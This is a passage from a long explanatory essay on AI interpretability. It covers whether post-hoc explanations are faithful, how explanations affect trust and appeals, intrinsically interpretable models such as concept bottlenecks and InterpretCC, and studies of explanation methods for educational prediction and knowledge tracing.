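Checking the explanation does not help much either. In Bordt and colleagues' view, an examiner can at best test whether it is consistent with the decision, and both notices would pass. An examiner with enough access to do more would not need the explanation, because she could test the decisions directly, for example by changing the applicant's sex in the record and running the model again. Bordt and colleagues conclude that any organisation with a black-box model has considerable discretion, which regulation cannot completely remove. A society unwilling to grant that discretion would have to forbid black boxes for such decisions.

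The argument is strong where the law lets the provider choose the method, as Regulation B does, but weaker where someone else makes the choices. For example, a regulator could fix the reference, the groups of features and the treatment of joint effects before any lender sees an application. The lender could not then choose the most convenient reason in each case, though it could still design its model with the fixed procedure in mind.

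The conflict of interest is also only partial. A bank loses money if it rejects a good customer because of a misreported debt, so it has some reason to help her find the error, but no such reason to reveal that it discriminated against her.

### Explained rulings and fewer appeals

People respond well to explanations of decisions that go against them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

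People's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

Other studies have found similar effects. In *Rejected by an AI?*, job applicants' average rating of the fairness of an AI's rejection was 1.86 without an explanation and 2.18 with one. An unexplained rejection by a human was also rated 2.18. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that more interpretable rulings reduced the difference.

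These results do not show that the explanations helped people judge whether a decision was right. In the court experiment, a general explanation of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation, even though a general explanation does little to help the losing party find a mistake in her own case. The ruling was also imaginary, so participants could not check the explanation against anything, and an unfaithful one might have reassured them just as well.

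That would matter in a real court, because appeals are one way to correct mistakes. Suppose 20 people lose their cases because the AI used a wrong entry in their records. Fifteen would appeal without an explanation, but only 12 would do so after reading a plausible reason that does not mention the entry. Three more mistakes would go uncorrected, and the court may take the drop in appeals as a sign that people accept its rulings. A faithful explanation that mentioned the entry could instead increase appeals, since it would give all 20 grounds to appeal.

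## Is it better to build models that can be understood directly?

An *intrinsically interpretable* model, such as a lender's model that adds up points, needs no post-hoc explanation because people can read its computation directly. It therefore avoids the errors that Rudin expects in every explanation of a black box. Whether it predicts less accurately than a black box, as many developers assume, depends a good deal on the kind of data.

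### Rules, scores and curves

If the university cares only about who gets a flag, it can replace the student-risk formula with a simpler *rule list*. The list flags a student if her quiz score is low. If her score isn't low, it flags her only if she logged in just a few times. The list gives the same flags as the formula for all eight kinds of student, and it makes clear that forum posts never decide a flag. A *scoring system* can also give the same flags, using small whole numbers. It could give 3 points for a low quiz score, 3 for few logins and 1 for no forum posts, and flag anyone with at least 3.

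Programs look for such models by minimising errors plus a penalty for size:

$$\min_f\ \frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{training cases}} + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

Here size can be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice in which the rules predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On records from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. An auditor can also see immediately that they treat young men differently from young women, but would have to search for such a difference in a black box.

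*Additive models* keep the whole scale of a feature instead of cutting it into pieces:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the curves' heights. In a *neural additive model*, a small neural network produces each curve. A plot shows the curve's shape, which a single attribution can hide. The function 4*t* − 3*t*² gave a student who spent ten hours a week online an attribution of 1, as a straight line would have. On a plot, she could see that the curve peaks at 6.7 hours and that more time online would lower her predicted mark.

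Additive models have trouble with features that act together. For the yes-or-no warning signs, the closest additive formula is the one that LIME fits at *w* = 1, 0.25 + 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*, which misses every student's risk by 0.15. Its flags are all correct, but its ranking is not. It gives a student with a low quiz score and few logins a risk of 0.85, and one with a low quiz score and no forum posts 0.65, while the true risks are 0.7 and 0.8. A university with one place left on a summer course would offer it to the wrong student. The developer can repair the model exactly with a term for the pair:

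$$0.1 + 0.6a + 0.6b - 0.6ab + 0.1c$$

With 40 features, though, the developer has to find out which of the 780 pairs need such a term, and people have to read every term the developer adds.

### Predicting named concepts first

Rules and curves are readable only if the features mean something, and a single pixel doesn't. A *concept bottleneck*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits the network into two stages:

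$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

The first stage, φ, turns the input into scores for named concepts. The second, ψ, predicts the answer from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. Training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong answers, so someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

The explanation from the network in the dermatology trial could include a visual characteristic that had played no part in the diagnosis. In a bottleneck model, the diagnosis could depend only on the scores for the characteristics. A doctor who disagreed with a score could also correct it and see whether the diagnosis changed.

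### InterpretCC: choosing which features to use

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, left the predicting network opaque and restricted what reaches it. In their simpler design, *feature gating*, a first network called the gate receives all the features and scores each one. It sets every feature that scores below a threshold to zero, and a second network predicts from the rest:

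$$\hat{y} = f(\mathcal{M}(x))$$

where 𝓜 is the mask that the gate produces for this particular student. An all-or-nothing choice gives training no gradient to work with, so the researchers used a smooth stand-in, the Gumbel-softmax, which lets errors in the prediction adjust the gate. A penalty on the mask keeps the number of features small. On data from online courses, the gate let through about a tenth of the 45 features, or four or five per student.

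The second design, *group routing*, starts with people sorting the features into groups. Each group has its own network, called an expert, which receives only that group's features:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{\text{group } i})$$

The gate sets the weights *G*, and a weight of zero removes the group. All the experts keep some weight during training, but the gate switches off the weakest ones when the model is in use. For the courses, the researchers grouped the features in three ways: by the paper that proposed them, by aspects of study behaviour such as effort and regularity, and by asking GPT-4. A teacher might then learn that a prediction rested mostly on regularity and partly on effort.

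The gate receives every feature, so its choice of categories can itself carry information. Swamy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their models support explanations of the form "because and only because" the selected categories applied. Suppose the gate passes on only forum posts for students from certain postcodes, and only the quiz score for everyone else. The predictor could learn to predict failure whenever the quiz score is missing, and the explanation would mention only forum posts. *InterpretCC* does not report that its gate behaves this way, but the researchers trained the gate and the predictor together. Neil Jethani and colleagues found in 2021 that explainers trained jointly with a model often encode its answer in this way, according to Madsen and colleagues in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*.

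The explanation also leaves out how the second network uses what it receives. A teacher would learn that the quiz score counted, but not whether a higher score would have helped.

The table shows the percentage of new cases that each model got right. For the courses, each model used the first 40% of the course to predict who would pass, and the figures are balanced accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary network | Neural additive model | Feature gating | Group routing |
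|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing course | 82.8 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics course | 73.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Water treatment course | 73.9 | 73.1 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| African cities course | 74.9 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| News topics | 89.9 | not tested | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.1 | not tested | 88.2 | 91.8 |

InterpretCC mostly performed about as well as the ordinary network and sometimes better. The clear exception is feature gating on the breast cancer data, where it scored more than 11 points lower even though the gate kept about 40% of the features.

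The experiments are good evidence that a network can do without most of the features in these courses, but weak evidence that leaving them out makes it more accurate. The group-routing column shows the best of the three groupings for each course. With the same grouping for every course, the average over the four courses was between 75.1% and 78.0%, depending on the grouping, against 76.2% for the ordinary network. The geomatics course had only 452 students, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing, so a difference of nine points there is about four students. Using another form of the penalty on the mask raised feature gating's result on that course from 72% to 81%.

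### What 56 teachers thought of it

The same researchers recruited 56 teachers online and asked them to imagine helping with the signal processing course. The teachers saw four interpretable models' predictions for four real students, and each prediction came with a short text and a graph. One of the comparison models was a *self-explaining neural network*, which learns its own concepts and shows typical examples of them. The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

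| Quality | Neural additive model | Self-explaining network | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps with feedback to the student | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Complete | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Concise | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
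| Weighted average | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Feature gating did significantly better than both other methods on every measure except completeness. Group routing did only slightly better overall than the self-explaining network, although its groups came from research on how students learn. The teachers seem to have preferred a short list of concrete features to a short list of categories.

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, calls this the first known study of how people perceive intrinsically interpretable models. The study cannot show that such models serve teachers better than post-hoc explanations do, because no teacher saw a SHAP chart or a prediction without an explanation, and nobody measured whether teachers' judgements or feedback improved. The researchers also had to rework the two competing models' explanations heavily for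 a lay audience, so the ratings partly reflect that editing.

The reasons behind a readable model's predictions can also be impossible to act on. Swamy and colleagues concede this about their breast cancer model, which grouped the features by cell nucleus. A patient can't act on knowing that one nucleus affected the prediction more than another.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

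Rudin's main argument that it does not starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where *f\** is the best model and ε is the extra error that the developer will accept. If the set is large, Rudin reasons, it will often contain a model simple enough to read. For the student flags, the original formula, the rule list, the scoring system and the additive formula all belong to the set even with ε at zero. Lesia Semenova and colleagues found in 2022 that these sets are large in practice.

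The argument gives developers a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that they will find one, because every model in a large set could be complicated. Which models belong to the set also depends on what the university counts as an error. If the university needs each student's risk and not only a flag, the rule list is no longer in the set, and neither is the additive formula unless ε is large.

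On tables of meaningful features, the search for an accurate, readable model often succeeds. Nair and colleagues' restricted network predicted loan defaults slightly better than an unrestricted one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that a linear model of New York apartment prices was almost as accurate with two features as with eight. But in the *InterpretCC* experiments, the neural additive model scored one to eight points lower than the ordinary network on four of the five real datasets it could handle, though it scored slightly higher on an artificial one. So a university with 40 features should build the readable model first, compare it with a black box on students whose data was not used to train either model, and then decide whether any gain in accuracy justifies losing a direct explanation.

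Some of the gap may also be due to research priorities. Madsen and colleagues point out that most research considers only predictive performance, so the people who design readable models are always catching up.

Images and text are harder to model this way. An additive model of text would need a separate network for every word, so Swamy and colleagues left it out of their two text tasks. Group routing did match a small language model on those tasks. It sorted words into the subject headings that libraries use, so "school" went to social sciences. But on news articles, the "Language" group was active much more often than the others, and the researchers suspect that it collected words that didn't closely match any group. An explanation that named this group would correctly describe the route through the network, but the reader would learn almost nothing about the article from it.

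### A language model with concepts built in

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published the largest test so far of whether a language model can have a concept bottleneck. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper starts from two conditions that an attribution must meet to be faithful.

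The condition they call *agreement* requires the attribution to predict what happens when someone intervenes:

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

Here Δℓ is the actual change in the model's score for a word after the intervention, Δ̂ℓ is the change the attribution implies, and ξ is the error allowed. The infidelity metric tests much the same thing. The other condition, *validity*, requires the model to have been trained on the altered inputs that the test uses. A photograph with grey holes fails this condition if the network was trained only on whole photographs.

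Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition for concepts through its last layers. Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score for a word *y* is also a sum:

$$\ell_y = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

Deleting a concept at that point changes the score by exactly the amount the attribution gives. To supply the names, the company built a system that labelled 1.5 trillion tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) of text with more than 33,000 concepts.

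Guide Labs attributes the model's output to input words using Integrated Gradients, with a mask as the baseline. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so its training covers inputs with missing words. This makes the mask a better baseline than an arbitrary one, but it only partly meets the validity condition, because Integrated Gradients also evaluates mixtures of the mask and the word, which training doesn't cover. Simply replacing the word with the mask would meet the condition better.

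It is hard to isolate how much performance is lost by making the model interpretable. Steerling-8B's base model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 6 points below the average for six open models of similar size, which scored between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which could explain much of the difference. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on another set of benchmarks, about 12 points below the average for five other instruction-trained models, which scored between 27.9 and 55.4.

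The team made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The layer's share of the parameters fell from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B. This is encouraging, but the team compared the full-size model with other groups' models, not with a version trained the same way without the concept layer.

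Concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to the finished model's output, but the model is less readable than that suggests, because the figure includes unnamed concepts that a reader cannot interpret without further work. The other 11% came from outside the concepts, and the team kept this part because models without it were noticeably less capable. Everything before the concept layer is an ordinary opaque network, so a reader of Steerling-8B's output can see that the concept "medicine" favoured a word, but not why the network detected medicine in the text. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified attributions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

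### What a readable part can hide

A concept's name can be incomplete even when its stated effect on the output is exact. The Guide Labs paper gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Deleting it would change the output by the stated amount, but a reader would not learn that gender was involved. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. It can happen because concept scores are usually fractions and training rewards any use of them that improves the answer. A network could score a student's "effort" as 0.61 instead of 0.60 whenever the student came from a certain postcode, and the second stage could use that difference.

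Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training the two stages separately and giving the second one the true concept labels. Guide Labs did something similar early in training but gradually phased it out, because a model in use has no true labels. It also penalised overlap between the named concepts and the rest, but its measure of overlap still rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. Rounding every score to yes or no would leave less room for hidden information but might reduce accuracy.

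Attention also proved harder to interpret than it first seemed. The network multiplies each of its internal states by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights show how much each state counts. People took a large weight at a word's position to mean that the word was important. In the networks of the time, however, an earlier layer had already mixed information from other words into each position, so a large weight at "dull" might reflect the words around it. From 2019 onwards, several groups published evidence against reading the weights this way. *Neural module networks* raised similar doubts. They answer a question by assembling a readable program, with steps such as "find", "filter" and "take the largest number", but each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

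Madsen and colleagues conclude from such cases that developers should measure the faithfulness of intrinsic explanations, as they would for any other explanation. The objection is much stronger for InterpretCC and Steerling-8B, which are readable at one point in a longer computation. It has little force against a rule list or an additive model, because people can read the whole computation.

### Seeing a model's workings and missing its mistakes

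People may not benefit even from a model they can read in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

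In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. Those shown a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although the model predicted prices more accurately than they did. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had similar results.

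The later experiments suggest that the formula took attention away from the apartment itself. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. A university that shows teachers a readable model should therefore also point out students with unusual records, and could ask teachers for their own view before showing them the model.

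The participants were laypeople who spent only a few minutes on the task, so the result is weak evidence about how well a developer or auditor would do after studying a formula for a day. It also isn't evidence for post-hoc methods, because the black-box groups received no explanations. But it does weaken the case for using forward simulation to test usefulness, because the people who could best predict what the model would do were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

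### Training ordinary models so that people can check the explanations

A company can keep its general-purpose network and still train it to be easier to explain faithfully. One approach is to adjust the network until a chosen method explains it faithfully. If a second network produces the explanations, it may encode the answer in them, as Jethani and colleagues found, so later researchers have trained the two networks separately. Usha Bhalla and colleagues avoided a second network by using a fixed procedure to remove unnecessary features, and they trained the model to predict well from the rest.

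Another approach makes faithfulness easy to measure. Madsen and colleagues describe models whose developers hide random parts of the input during training, so that later tests that remove information use inputs similar to the training data. The university could mark the quiz score as "not available" in some training records and the logins in others. When it later removed the physics student's quiz score, the drop in her risk would no longer be partly due to the record being unlike those used in training. A program can then use this test to improve any starting explanation until it scores well. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing the models' design. The search can be slow because it has to try combinations of features.

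This training also changes what hiding a feature measures. A model trained on records that often lack the quiz score learns to estimate it from the logins. Hiding the score then measures only the effect of information that the other features can't supply, much as in the conditional version of SHAP. An auditor who hid the postcode might see almost no effect because the model had learned to infer it from a student's school, even though the model used the postcode whenever it was available. The university would also still have to choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even if the altered records resembled the training data.

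## What do studies of explanations in education show?

Studies in education have found that different explanation methods often give different explanations for the same students. They have also found that teachers and students like explanations and can usually think of a way to use them. Few studies have tested whether students who receive explanations learn more.

Models in education make several kinds of prediction. An early-warning system predicts whether a student will fail a course, a tutoring program predicts whether the student will answer the next question correctly, and an assistant for tutors assesses whether a tutor's response to a student was good.

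A lender's explanation is adequate if the applicant can use it to check and challenge the decision. A student's explanation should also help her learn, so it has to name something that she or her teacher can act on before the course ends. It can also change the behaviour that the model uses as input. A student who reads that her few logins raised her predicted risk can log in every day without studying, which might lower the prediction without improving her physics.

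### Five methods on the same students

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) compared five explanation methods on five online courses that the Swiss university EPFL ran between 2013 and 2015. They left out students who dropped out early, whose failure a simple model could predict from two weeks of grades. That left 19,805 students. For each course, they trained a neural network on 42 features per week, such as time spent on videos and how late the student watched the lectures. The networks' balanced accuracy on new students was between 91% and 97%.

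The researchers used LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two counterfactual methods, DiCE and CEM. DiCE looks for the smallest change to a student's record that would reverse the prediction. CEM looks for features that must stay absent for the prediction to stand. The counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student, so the researchers explained the predictions for only 100 students in each course, half of whom had passed.

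They converted every explanation into importance scores between 0 and 1, ignoring whether a feature counted for or against the student. They then compared the methods by rank correlation and by the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which measures how differently two explanations spread their importance over the features:

$$D(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

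Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the total importance that the two explanations give each feature. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the explanations have no feature in common. For the physics student, single removal gives forum posts all the importance and Shapley values give them a seventh, so the distance is 0.83.

The two versions of SHAP gave similar explanations in every course, as they should. LIME's explanations were far from those of all the other methods. DiCE was closer to SHAP than to CEM, although DiCE and CEM both search for counterfactuals. The researchers plotted each method's scores for each course as a single point, and the points clustered by method, not by course. They concluded that the choice of method influenced the explanation much more than the course did. A teacher comparing the explanations for two of her courses might therefore see similar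 reasons in both because the same method produced them, even if the students had different problems.

Some of this disagreement comes from settings and definitions. LIME's explanations include at most ten features by default, while a ten-week course with 42 features per week has 420 numbers to rank. CEM and DiCE are also designed to answer different questions. The methods agreed more about the most important features than about the rest. In one course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total, where full agreement would have produced five and complete disagreement 25. For a teacher whose screen shows only a few reasons, agreement on the top features matters more than the order of the rest.

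Swamy and colleagues also tried to check the explanations against the known structure of a course. In a signal processing course, week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. They trained networks to predict how well students would do on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9, then checked whether the explanations gave importance to the earlier weeks. For week 5, LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some importance to week 4. For week 9, LIME did not show the connection to the earlier weeks, and SHAP and CEM showed it only faintly.

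This was mainly a test of plausibility. A network may predict the week 9 assignment from what a student did in week 8 without using week 5, and a faithful explanation should then leave week 5 out. The researchers acknowledge that the network may not have used the connections they were looking for.

### Which explanation do professors trust?

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers to see how they judged explanations. Most were professors or lecturers in science and engineering. The first five interviews were a pilot, so the results come from the other 21. Each teacher imagined teaching one of two similar courses and picked the features most likely to distinguish students who pass from students who fail. The interviewer then presented three explanations for each course without naming the methods. One came from LIME, one came from SHAP,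 and the third was a counterfactual explanation that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by turning some signs of passing into signs of failing.

| Course | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted LIME most | Trusted the wrong explanation most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with videos before class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

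The teachers chose the wrong explanation in 12 of 42 choices, close to the 14 expected if they had picked at random. Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses they judged. The sample is small, and none of the teachers judged their own course, but the result is strong evidence against letting experts choose a method by looking at its output.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the teachers trusted whichever explanation confirmed what they already believed, but their own check supports this only weakly. The features that teachers had picked beforehand matched the explanation they later trusted in about 26% of cases, and the paper does not give the match rate for the explanations they rejected. If that rate was also about 26%, prior beliefs about features did not guide the teachers' choice.

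SHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed. In the numerical analysis and geomatics courses, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student attempted as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of success. A teacher deciding whether to recommend more practice would have received conflicting advice.

Even so, 18 of the 21 teachers thought of at least one way to improve a course after seeing which features changed most in importance between the two courses. They suggested reordering the material, spreading problems more evenly over the weeks and shortening the videos. Nobody tried these ideas on a course, and an experienced teacher could probably have produced similar ones from any list of features. The interviews therefore measured the teachers' opinions and inventiveness, not whether the explanations led to better teaching.

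The teachers also wanted more detail about how a feature's value affected the result, and background on the students, such as what they knew before the course. Many found it hard to accept that an explanation could list time spent on videos as important without showing whether more of it was good or bad. Their complaint is sensible, since teachers need to know this to give advice. The disagreements led Swamy, in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, to turn from post-hoc methods to readable models such as InterpretCC.

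### Knowledge tracing

An early-warning system makes one prediction about a whole course, while a tutoring program has to choose the next question after every answer. To do this, the program uses *knowledge tracing*, which estimates from a learner's past answers what she knows and whether she will answer the next question correctly.

The classic version, *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. It uses four numbers for each skill: the probability that she had mastered it at the start, the probability *T* of learning it at each attempt, the probability *G* of guessing right without mastery, and the probability *S* of slipping despite mastery. If *L* is the current probability of mastery, then after a right answer it becomes

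$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}$$

and the chance of learning from the attempt raises it further, to *L′* + (1 − *L′*)*T*.

Suppose the tutoring program gives the physics student a 40% chance of having mastered vectors (*L* = 0.4), with *G* = 0.2, *S* = 0.1 and *T* = 0.15. A right answer raises *L* to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and then to 0.79 after the learning step. A wrong answer would lower it to 0.22 after the same step. This calculation is simple enough to follow without a separate explainer. But the model treats every skill separately and, in its standard form, leaves out forgetting.

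In 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues replaced these four numbers with a neural network that reads the whole sequence of answers. Their method, *deep knowledge tracing*, often predicts better but is a black box. It can also behave strangely, for example by raising its estimate of a skill after a wrong answer.

In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether SHAP could explain such predictions reliably. They used two datasets from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. One contained 2.6 million answers by 18,022 students, and the other contained 241,212 answers by 2,062 students. They trained a model of up to 300 decision trees, rather than a neural network, on 13 features with meaningful names, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's earlier accuracy on the skill. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models,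 calculates their Shapley values exactly.

The tree-based model had an AUC of 0.777 on the larger dataset and 0.786 on the smaller, compared with 0.700 and 0.720 for deep knowledge tracing. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers gave the tree-based model only the information the deep network received, it scored 0.697 and 0.717, so its advantage had come from the extra information rather than the type of model.

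SHAP's overall ranking of the 13 features hardly changed when the researchers trained the model on different samples of students, with average rank correlations from 0.989 to 1. It was also almost the same whether they replaced absent features with values from other students or used a method close to the conditional definition of Shapley values.

The study tested faithfulness with remove and retrain, measuring the fall in AUC. It compared SHAP with two older rankings. *Split gain* adds up how much each feature improves the fit of the trees, and *permutation importance* measures how much worse the model does when someone shuffles that feature's values. The table gives the AUC after removal on the larger dataset. A lower AUC means the ranking had found more important features.

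| Features removed | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

SHAP beat random removal every time, but so did the older rankings on this dataset, and none of the three was consistently best. Padi and colleagues therefore claim only that a reasonable ranking passes the test. Several features also overlap, which weakens any test that retrains the model.

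### A faithful explanation of a faulty model

An earlier version of the same study shows how a SHAP ranking can be faithful to the model and still lead to bad teaching advice. In the smaller dataset, a question that tested several skills appeared in consecutive entries, one for each skill, all with the same answer. A feature meant to record the student's accuracy on her last ten answers could therefore include the answer the model was supposed to predict.

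The model relied heavily on this feature, and SHAP ranked it first, with an average attribution of 1.384. The researchers had grouped it with features about the timing of practice, so they concluded that timing mattered most on this dataset and gave advice about spaced review. After they removed the copies, the feature's attribution fell to 0.213 and it dropped to fifth place. Problem difficulty then ranked first in both datasets, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion and advice.

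The removal test had produced a warning sign in the faulty data. The model's AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.817 when the researchers removed the second-ranked feature as well as the first, which should not happen if both contain useful information. Such tests are therefore worth running even if they cannot prove an explanation faithful. A stability test would not have helped, because a model trained on the same faulty records will make the same mistake every time.

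These results concern rankings over thousands of answers, but a teacher usually wants to know about one student. Padi and colleagues did not test whether explanations of single predictions are stable or faithful, which they call their most consequential unfinished work. In one of their examples, a student had answered all 21 test questions wrong, and the model gave her a 10.8% chance of getting a question right. SHAP's main reasons were her low accuracy on recent answers and on the skill. Even if this explanation is completely faithful, a teacher learns little more from it than that the student is likely to get the next question wrong because she got the earlier ones wrong, and learns nothing about what she misunderstands.

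### Building educational rules into the network

Danial Hooshyar of Tallinn University and his co-authors think education should move away from post-hoc methods and towards *neural-symbolic* models, which combine a neural network with rules that people can read. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír et al., 2025) lists nine persistent faults in the field, including the use of unreliable methods such as SHAP and LIME to explain black boxes.

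Hooshyar and Yang (2024) compared explanations from neural-symbolic models with those from SHAP and LIME. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the neural-symbolic explanations were more faithful and fitted educational principles better. The better fit is separate from faithfulness and is evidence only of plausibility, because a model with educational rules built in will naturally produce explanations that sound educational.

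The 2026 paper applies the approach to knowledge tracing. Its model, Responsible-DKT, adds up contributions from three sources. The first is an ordinary recurrent network that reads the student's answers in order, and the second is an average over the student's earlier work on the same skill or quiz. The third is a pair of rules that count two right answers in a row as evidence of mastery and three wrong answers as evidence against it. The model learns the weight of each rule during training.

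The researchers tested the new model on 21,471 records of sixth-grade mathematics from Opiq, a learning platform widely used in Estonian schools. With all the training data and the longest histories, the model had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for deep knowledge tracing. With a tenth of the training data, the figures were 0.88 and 0.76. The new model's predictions moved in the wrong direction, for example upwards after a wrong answer, in 36% of updates, compared with 44% for deep knowledge tracing.

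These are large gains, but the test group had only 30 students. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the mastery rules. A version without built-in knowledge did no better than deep knowledge tracing, but that version may also have lacked the average over earlier work, which the paper counts as one of the symbolic rules. This average appeared more often than either mastery rule and had the largest typical contribution.

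The explanations are less direct than the design suggests. A reader can see which of the three sources contributed to a prediction and whether a rule applied, but the recurrent network remains opaque. To show which earlier answers mattered, the researchers used gradient times input, a post-hoc method. In one example, most of a student's earlier answers pushed the prediction towards a right answer, yet the model predicted a wrong one. A teacher who saw only those contributions could not tell why.

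Hooshyar and colleagues did not compare these explanations with SHAP or LIME, and no teacher or student used them. There is therefore better evidence that built-in rules improve predictions than that they improve explanations. The choice of model also affects the explanation. In *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025) found that different families of model relied on different factors in Estonian pupils' data, so a school that wants to know what influences learning should look at more than one model.

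### Do explanations help students learn?

The most direct evidence comes from the Adaptive CSP applet, a tutoring program at the University of British Columbia. It teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, where each variable must be given a value without breaking the rules that connect them, as in making a timetable without clashes. Students work through a problem on a diagram, and the program gives them hints when they seem to be using it badly.

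The hints come from rules that researchers extracted from the records of 110 earlier students. A program sorted those students into two groups that behaved differently and learned different amounts, then searched for behaviour typical of each group. For instance, students in the weaker group often reset the problem or let the applet solve it. When a new student behaves like that group, the applet adds up the weights of the matching rules behind each possible hint and gives the hint with the highest total.

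In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added explanations of why a student received a hint and how the applet chose it. Because the applet follows explicit rules, these explanations can describe its actual procedure. The researchers compared students who could open the explanations with students who could not.

Students who received explanations trusted the applet's hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again. But the effect on learning depended on students' characteristics, as did the attention they paid to the explanations. The characteristics that mattered across the study were conscientiousness, a skill related to reading, and *need for cognition* (the enjoyment of mental effort), which Buçinca and colleagues had also examined.

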